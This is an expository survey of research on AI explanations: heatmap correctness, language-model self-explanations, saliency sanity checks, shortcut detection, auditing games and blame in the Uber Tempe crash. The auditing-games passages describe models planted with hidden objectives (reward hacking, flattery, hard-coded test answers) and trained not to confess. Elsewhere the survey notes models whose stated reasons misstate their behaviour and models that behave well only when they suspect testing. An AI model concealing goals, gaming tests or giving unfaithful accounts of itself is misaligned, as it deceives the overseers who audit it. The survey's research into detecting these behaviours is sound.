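Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied how correct an explanation was. They showed 200 people jagged curves that an AI supposedly sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap highlighted that stretch. Because the researchers had written the rule and used no real model, they knew what a correct explanation would be. To make some explanations less correct, they moved the highlight sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. Each person practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

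| Share of the highlight in the right place | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Correctness mattered, but people's performance did not fall steadily as correctness fell. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference because people were already close to guessing, and the effect of lowering it from 100% to 85% was uncertain. The averages also hide large differences between people. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many others stayed near chance. Fewer people did well when the heatmaps were less correct.

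Of the 23 people who predicted successfully, 12 described the rule correctly, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, since an abstract curve is hard to describe. People's sense of how well they understood the AI was also unreliable. Among those shown the least correct heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how it worked, although as a group they predicted barely better than a coin toss.

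Baer and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so their study can compare correct explanations with incorrect ones but cannot tell whether a correct explanation is better than none. It does show that faithfulness is not enough, because a heatmap can mark exactly the right stretch of the curve without showing how the model uses it.

### When language models explain themselves

A self-explanation from a language model might avoid this problem, because it can state a rule in plain words. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help with prediction. Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), takes the improvement in accuracy and divides it by the largest improvement possible:

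$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose predictors are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% with one. Accuracy rises by 6 points out of a possible 20, so the NSG is 0.30, meaning the explanations removed a net 30% of the errors. The same 6-point gain starting from 50% would give an NSG of only 0.12. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

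Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models at the start of 2026. The models answered yes-or-no questions built from seven standard datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave, and explained their answers. Each question was paired with a counterfactual version, making 7,000 pairs. For most of the datasets, the counterfactual used another real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Earlier researchers had often inserted random words or had a language model rewrite the question, which can produce nonsense.

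Five language models, including four of the 18 that produced the explanations, acted as predictors. Each saw the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, and predicted the model's new answer once without the explanation and once with it. Each of the 18 models' explanations helped on average. GPT-5.2's explanations raised prediction accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of about 35%. Across models, the NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest model to 37%. Larger models' explanations helped more within some families, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

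Even perfectly faithful explanations would not bring the score to 100%, because language models sometimes answer the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues estimated that the highest possible score was 78% for one model, which scored 36%, and 91% for another, which scored 35%. Inconsistent answers therefore account for only a minor part of the shortfall.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the model's knowledge of itself. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by 1.7 to 3.0 points in other families. The researchers take this drop as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own workings. They may be right, but the substitute explanations still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

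Some of the benefit also came from correcting the predictors' tendency to assume that any change in the question would change the answer. Without explanations, when the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this range to 12% to 20%. Predictions did improve, but a reader without this tendency would gain less from the explanations.

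### Explanations that mislead everyone

Averages can hide misleading explanations. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors wrongly predict the model's answer to the altered question after reading it. This happened in about 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, and the smallest models did worst.

Their clearest example comes from a set of moral dilemmas about a self-driving car. Going straight would kill four men, and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect it to go straight again when the men and women changed places, but it swerved, so the four men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

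Explanations helped least on these dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6%, against 43% on a diabetes dataset. Some smaller models scored well below zero. One version of Google's Gemma 3 scored −30%, which means predictors would have done better to ignore its explanations. Someone who relies on the encouraging average across all seven datasets could badly overestimate how much explanations help on questions like these, where a stated principle matters most.

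### Which kind of explanation helps, and whom?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several forms of language-model explanation on reading-comprehension questions. One model answered a question about a passage, and a second language model used the explanation to predict the first model's answer to another question about the same passage. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched that answer exactly.

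| What the predictor received | Gain in exact matches, in points, across three models |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence with the highest attribution score | 10 to 17 |
| A short explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The word with the highest attribution score | −1 to 1 |

The single words failed because they lacked enough context. When a language model rewrote the attributions as a fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 points. Self-explanations are not always better than attributions, since the short ones written after the answer did much worse than a sentence that an attribution method picked out.

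Much of the large gain from chains of thought came from reasoning about the passage that would help anyone answer questions on it. Hong and Roth also gave the predictor one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Reasoning from Llama 3 added 24 points when the predictor was guessing Llama's own answers and 18 on average when it was guessing those of the other two models.

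All of these predictors were language models. In an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, by then an old model, would answer follow-up questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. That is 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could well be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

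Participants' written reasons help explain the gap. Explanations worked when they included a criterion that also answered the follow-up question. One explanation was that programmes in the United States provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, which a participant could use to predict GPT-4's answer about who is guaranteed lunch at school. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. After reading one that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, a participant reasoned that GPT-4 would answer that police officers are in danger, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

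Language-model predictors gained far more in the same study, about 15 to 30 points on average. But their guesses matched people's only about 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers, so results from AI predictors, including those of Mayne and colleagues, are weak evidence about people. Like the results from Chen's trained programs, they measure whether an explanation contains usable information, but people may not find it.

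### Predicting surprising behaviour

Most of the cases so far were ordinary questions that researchers chose in advance. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for puzzling behaviour. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. A second AI model reads the responses and flags anything unexpected. An AI investigator then makes several edits to the prompt, usually 10 to 15 for the evaluation data, and reruns the model to see how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, a judge model checks whether these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

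A user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function takes a random fraction, multiplies it by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. The investigator suspected that the parameter names had caused the error, since "max" suggests an upper limit, and renamed them `a` and `b` without changing the arithmetic. The number of responses with the error fell from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also led to the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

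Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a prediction test. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. Edits that made little difference were hard to rule out, because the investigator had thought them promising enough to try.

Some predictors also had a tool for reading the model's activations. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations down into features with short labels. A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation in a sentence or two. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

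None of the three tools helped. For Gemma, the predictor scored 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that it rates every edit that matters above every edit that doesn't. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, with more tool calls, or with predictors from OpenAI and Google. Google's did markedly worse with two of the tools.

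The researchers' main explanation is that the tools' output described what was present in the activations but not what caused what. The output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question. But the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. The predictor had to infer the link from hints, most of which it could already get from the conversation.

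Sometimes the hints made predictions worse. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch but named no channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and the behaviour disappeared when the investigator changed that default. The autoencoder produced descriptions about famous streamers. With these descriptions, the predictor attributed the choice to the streamer's fame and predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Without them, it had leaned towards the right answer. Across the test, this autoencoder made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, which helped on some edits and hurt on others by about as much.

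The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, where researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and investigators try to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours leave something unusual in the activations, while the cause of a natural mistake is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. They leave open whether activations lack the causal information or better tools could extract it.

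### Why the results differ

Mayne and colleagues found that models' self-explanations help with prediction, while Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations from activation tools don't. A self-explanation normally gives a reason for the model's answer, such as that the patient is at risk *because* of her age. A predictor needs that connection, and the activation tools almost never supplied it. A stated reason can also be false, as with GPT-5.2's principle about active measures, but someone can test it.

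The predictors also started with different amounts of information. In Mayne's test they had little more than a question and a one-word answer, so any sensible explanation could add a lot. Karvonen's predictors read the model's whole response before they used a tool, and a long response often shows much of how the model approached the task. Karvonen's predictors were also stronger, and in Mayne's test the two best predictors gained less from explanations (about 5 points) than the other three (11 or 12).

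Finally, Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was unexpected. A conventional explanation, such as that chest pain is important in heart disease, helps when a model decides in the conventional way, but it doesn't help people work out why Gemma cannot read a short function.

This last difference probably matters most, because Karvonen and colleagues also tried self-explanations on their harder cases. They trained two models to explain their own puzzling behaviour, using the pipeline's findings as examples. On new cases, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Training models to answer yes or no about whether an edit would change their behaviour worked better, and brought them roughly level with Opus 4.8. But a model trained on data about itself did no better than a different model trained on the same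 data. This conflicts with the small advantage for self-knowledge that Mayne found, though the tests differ enough that both findings could be right.

### Why not just run the model?

An obvious objection to all these tests is that anyone who wants to know what a model will do with a new input can run the model on it. Karvonen and colleagues accept this objection to their own test and say that a good score on it is not useful in itself. They barred tools that alter a model's activations, because a predictor with such a tool could come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

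The objection is largely right for people who have access to the model. Running the model settled the question about `randomNum` more firmly than any explanation could, and a full investigation cost only a dollar or two in fees for the investigator. Explanations might still help people decide which experiments to run, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that activation tools are much needed for this either. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed researchers to the cause of a behaviour, and gave older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. The models' first three guesses included the published cause at least 60% of the time.

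But many people have no such access. Ben cannot send the lender's model a hundred invented applicants, and a patient cannot rerun a hospital's software with different symptoms. Even people who can run a model learn its answer for only one input at a time, and they may need to know about thousands that have not come up yet. The experiments on `randomNum` are useful to a programmer mainly because they support the general statement that Gemma relies on the names of the parameters, which she can apply to functions nobody has tested.

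Some questions also can't be settled by a clean experiment. For example, developers may want to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested, even though it wrote nothing about that suspicion. No simple edit to the prompt removes the suspicion without changing anything else. Karvonen and colleagues regard their test as a stand-in for such cases. On that view, because the activation tools did not improve predictions that researchers can check, there is less reason to rely on them when checking is impossible.

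## Can explanations reveal what is wrong with a model?

A developer cannot learn why a model makes mistakes just by running it again, because that only reproduces them. A full diagnosis takes five steps: she notices a fault, forms a hypothesis about its cause, changes the suspected cause to see whether the fault goes away, repairs the model, and tests the repaired version on new cases.

Suppose the lender learns that some people it refused have borrowed elsewhere and repaid. They all have high incomes, high debts and unfavoured postcodes, and they score 0.4. A developer compares them with similar applicants in favoured postcodes, who score 0.5, using Shapley values, which attribute the whole difference to the postcode. To test this, she changes only the postcode in their applications, and the model approves them. She then makes the obvious repair and deletes the postcode term from the formula.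 Although the explanation was right about the cause, the repair makes things worse, because the same people still score 0.4 and the model now also refuses the similar applicants in favoured postcodes.

Explanations help mostly with the hypothesis, although they sometimes expose a fault that nobody had noticed. The other steps need experiments.

### Horses, asthma and COVID-19

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language by reading the faces of his questioners, and could not answer when he couldn't see them. Machine-learning researchers use his name for models that get the right answers from a cue unrelated to the task, called a shortcut or a spurious cue.

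*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a flaw that heatmaps revealed in an image classifier. The study compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%, so the usual scores did not reveal the flaw. The study then used layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method that works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels. Heatmaps of the pixels' shares showed that the network's were concentrated on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's were concentrated in the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag.

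When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier detected a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the network. People had used these photographs as a benchmark for nearly a decade without noticing the tags.

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also used a program to group similar ones. This exposed a fault in the neural network, which recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that developers add to make photographs square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this fault when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object.

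In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, but that a model made of readable rules included one that said asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Relying on the rule to send them home would have put them in great danger.

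Measuring accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because the patients in the test data had received intensive care too. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew of ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what other similar patterns the networks had learned.

Their caution seems to have been justified. Caruana and colleagues later trained a modern readable model on data on 14,199 patients from the same project. It adds up 56 terms, each of which a doctor can inspect as a graph. The model showed the asthma pattern again and also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too get earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*,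 a later summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds that the 1990s network had probably learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody suspected this because the readable rules of the time did not include those patterns.

With the newer model, a doctor can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. This is a success for readable models more than for explanations of black boxes, since nobody explained the neural network. Researchers also cannot use past patients' records to confirm that the edited model is safer, because asthmatic patients in those records died less often.

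Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, while the negative images came from a collection of 112,120 taken at a single American hospital, so the networks could use any consistent difference between the two sources as a shortcut. The first sign of a problem was that the networks lost about half of their predictive performance when the researchers tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

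Heatmaps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the images and the letters that radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. To test whether the letters mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between positive and negative images. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction, and by significantly more than after swaps of random patches of the same size.

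Testing at new hospitals does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both sets of X-rays. If men caught the disease more often in both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still do well on the new images.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small models that each check for one possible shortcut. In a widely available COVID-19 dataset, these models could distinguish positive from negative X-rays by sharpness and by contrast. Three datasets curated by medical professionals had neither shortcut. A heatmap might well miss a cue like sharpness, which has no particular location in the image.

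### Heatmaps of scrambled networks

By editing images, Lapuschkin and DeGrave both confirmed what their heatmaps suggested. This check matters because some heatmaps hardly depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. A scrambled network has lost what it learned about birds, so its heatmap for a bird should change.

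The simplest method they tested uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Its heatmaps changed when they scrambled the network. But guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while working back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap however much they scrambled. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and requires no training.

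Integrated gradients, another popular method, multiplies gradients by the image itself, so the bird's outline remained visible after scrambling, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the originals. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken the heatmap for a sensible explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A network can memorise such labels, but it learns nothing that helps with new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. A method that gives the same heatmap whatever the network has learned cannot reveal that the network learned the wrong thing. A method that passes the tests can still mislead, since its heatmaps can change with the parameters and still be wrong.

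*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave a visibly different heatmap for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified was sensitive to scrambling.

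The replies show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, so it is more than an edge detector. But developers have to debug models with the images they have, and if those are ordinary photographs, they may still learn nothing about the model from a convincing heatmap.

### Faults that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later tested, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, whether explanations help people who do not know what fault to look for. They planted false cues in training images, such as stripes, a blurred background, or a hospital tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the class associated with that cue more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of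 the time.

The attribution methods usually highlighted a tag when an image contained one, even if the model did not rely on it. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog photographs, the gradient method scored 0.71 with models that relied on the tag and 0.76 with models that did not. A developer who trusted these heatmaps would have blamed the tag in both cases. All the attribution methods performed poorly on the blur, and they could not highlight a tag in images that had none.

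Comparing several explanation methods does not solve this problem. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) point out that researchers usually have no correct explanation to check the methods against, and that all the methods may agree and still be wrong. Removing the tag and rerunning the model is a better check, but someone has to suspect the tag first.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and some were told explicitly that the classifier might rely on false cues. The table gives their median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

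| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept method clearly rejected the faulty model. With this method, a user chooses a concept, such as stripes, and measures how much the model's output depends on it. It works well for checking a suspicion, but the user must first think of the concept to test.

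The results are a little less bleak than the researchers' conclusion that no method was effective without a warning. People who saw heatmaps rated the faulty model one point lower than people who saw no explanation, and they did not mark down the sound model. The lower rating doesn't identify the fault, but it might prompt a developer to run more tests. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some methods may detect unknown cues, using a measure that can compare different kinds of explanation. Both findings could be right, since an explanation may contain traces of a cue that people fail to spot.

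Lapuschkin and colleagues did find the copyright tag without suspecting it. It was easier to find because it was visible in the images they inspected, it was nowhere near the horse, and they had a second model whose heatmaps looked quite different. Famous cases like theirs are also a biased sample, because shortcuts that nobody notices don't get published. The aeroplane padding is perhaps a better guide to ordinary practice, since people overlooked it until a program compared heatmaps across the whole dataset.

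### Auditing games

A developer of a language model may be looking for a disposition that shows up only in some conversations, such as a habit of flattering users. In an auditing game, researchers plant such a trait in a model and test whether investigators can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the way training scores its answers. Three of the four teams of human investigators found the objective.

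People cannot play the same game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced them with an AI investigator. They planted 14 traits in models, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a bias against AI regulation, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method, which made 56 models in all. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right.

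The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use the model's internals. The tool had another AI model write the openings of many varied texts, which the audited model then continued.

Tools that read or alter activations helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had received the stricter training against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. One tool altered the activations to make the model more honest, and the overall success rate fell to 22.3%. Models often produced false confessions, which the investigator wasted time following up.

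Some tools produced a good clue that the investigator failed to use. One model tended to write code that passed tests only because the expected answers were built into it. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the behavior. The same tool did help with a model biased against AI regulation. It found features related to AI governance, and the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. Two of the tools that generated varied prompts did better, with 15 successes each.

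Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect it to narrow as AI investigators improve. People had similar trouble with LIME, when trained programs got more out of the explanations than most human readers did.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, whereas a fault that emerges in ordinary training may be more diffuse. The planting method also mattered in their own results. Across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the milder method, but in only 22.2% on models trained with conversations and the stricter one. Tools that make a model continue raw text suit models trained on documents that describe their fault, but training data seldom describes a natural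 fault.

Investigators in a game also know there is something to find, which gives them an advantage over a developer whose model appears healthy. This may partly explain why similar tools did not help Karvonen's predictors with natural behaviour.

### From a clue to a verified repair

Winning most of these games only requires naming the trait. A developer also needs the cause, and one of the clearest recent examples of finding it involves a fault that nobody planted. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or other languages. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, investigated with the kind of tool named in their title. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation *h* into a description *z*, and the other tries to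 reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average value of

$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. This rewards descriptions that preserve the information in the activation, but not descriptions that are true. The tool sometimes invents details, such as a king whom the text never mentions, though it usually gets the general theme right.

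Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* examines a conversation in which Claude switched to Russian. The descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was Russian, even before the user mentioned vodka, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This led the researchers to look for a problem in the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. The paper describes this data as the cause. The most direct way to confirm this would be to retrain the model without the faulty pairs and count the language switches.

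The tool can also help test its descriptions. When Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. A description that people can edit and test this way is more useful for diagnosis than one they can only read.

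The tool also did better than others when AI investigators had to find the underlying cause in Marks's model with the hidden objective. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that investigators using it succeeded in 12% of runs without access to the training data, while those with sparse autoencoders or conversation alone almost never did. However, 12% is still low for a fault that researchers planted on purpose.

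Researchers may know that a model contains the right information and still be unable to make the model use it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used methods including sparse autoencoders and direct changes to activations, and concludes that such methods could not correct language models' errors despite the models' near-perfect internal representations.

Repair is easier if developers plan for it. In a *concept bottleneck* model, the network first predicts concepts chosen by experts and then bases its answer on them, so an expert can correct a predicted concept and the model will update its answer. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a system for assessing arthritis in knee X-rays that became significantly more accurate when experts made such corrections. But experts have to supply the concepts in advance, and a set made for one task often does not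 work for another.

*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole sequence from fault to repair. The system collects a model's errors, looks for patterns in them and proposes testable causes. If it proposes that an audio model overlooks short sounds, for instance, it must specify in advance which recordings should be affected, what change should alter the answers, and by how much. It tries simple repairs first, such as rewording the prompt, and changes activations or retrains the model only if those fail. It then compares the repaired model with the original on cases it has set aside.

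This procedure improved performance in all 12 combinations of model family and input type that Liu and colleagues tested, by 1.4 to 10.9 percentage points. The gains on unseen cases are good evidence that the repairs worked, but weaker evidence for the diagnoses, because a clearer prompt can improve a model's answers even if the hypothesis behind it was wrong. The system draws on behaviour as well as activations, so the overall gains do not show how much the internal explanations contributed. Researchers could measure that by running the same search for repairs with and without those explanations.

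## Can explanations settle who is to blame for a harm?

A developer can find and fix a fault without knowing who is to blame for the harm it caused. Blame involves three questions: what caused the harm, who could have foreseen and prevented it, and who must pay. The person at fault is not always the one who must pay. When a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, for example, the driver is at fault, but the employer may have to pay.

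All three questions came up after the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own automated driving system and employed an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car hit Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk.

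### What the car recorded

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from that speed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used Uber's data to work out why the car did not stop. The table follows the log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

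| Seconds before impact | System's label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
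| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

Every time the label changed, the system discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never identified her steady path across the road. Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause deliberately because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when it began. By the time the pause ended, the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, and the engineers had not programmed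 the system to brake hard just to reduce the impact. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

This is an unusually good explanation of what a machine did, even though the log entries list the labels without showing what in the sensor data produced them. The investigators could criticise Uber without knowing that, because they expected any system under development to misclassify things sometimes and thought Uber should have planned for it. The pause and the discarded positions came from rules that people had written.

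### Too many causes, or none

Lawyers usually start with the *but-for test*, which a factor passes if the harm would not have happened without it. In Tempe, several factors seem to pass. Vasquez was looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and the NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with that braking switched on, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Uber also simulated the crash, using software from six months after it, and the car braked more than four seconds before the time of the original impact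 and avoided her. Herzberg would presumably also have lived if she had used the crosswalk 380 feet up the road.

In other cases, the but-for test finds no cause at all. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made the difference, since the candidate would have won 10–1 without it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), deal with this by asking how far the situation is from one in which the factor would be decisive. They define its degree of responsibility as

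$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the factor. Something that is not a cause even after such changes gets 0. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides to make it 6–5, and then any remaining supporter could reverse the result. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each gets 1. The six scores add up to 6, so they are not shares of anything. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also warns that they do not behave like probabilities.

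The same calculation works for Ben's loan. In his first application, no single change would have got him approved, so his income, debt and postcode all fail the but-for test. But each would become decisive after one other change. For example, his debt would be decisive if his income were high. All three therefore get 1/2, although their Shapley values differed. After his pay rise, his debt and postcode are each decisive on their own, so both get 1.

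A causal score also depends on how someone describes the case. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it anyway. If the description includes whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. If it includes only the two throws, both children count as causes. After an accident with a machine, investigators often need a log to tell which description is right.

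Even a good log does not settle who was to blame for the crash in Tempe. If the estimates and simulations are correct, the operator's inattention, the disabled brakes, the software's handling of labels and Herzberg's decision to cross there each get a score of 1. The measure therefore gives the victim the same score as the people who designed and supervised the car.

### From cause to fault

Whether someone is at fault for a harm depends on what they could have foreseen, as well as on what caused it. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient with high blood pressure. The treatment may have a degree of responsibility of 1, but if the doctor didn't know it was dangerous for such patients, perhaps nobody should blame him. They therefore define a separate *degree of blame*, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations that the person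 thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman who fired that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

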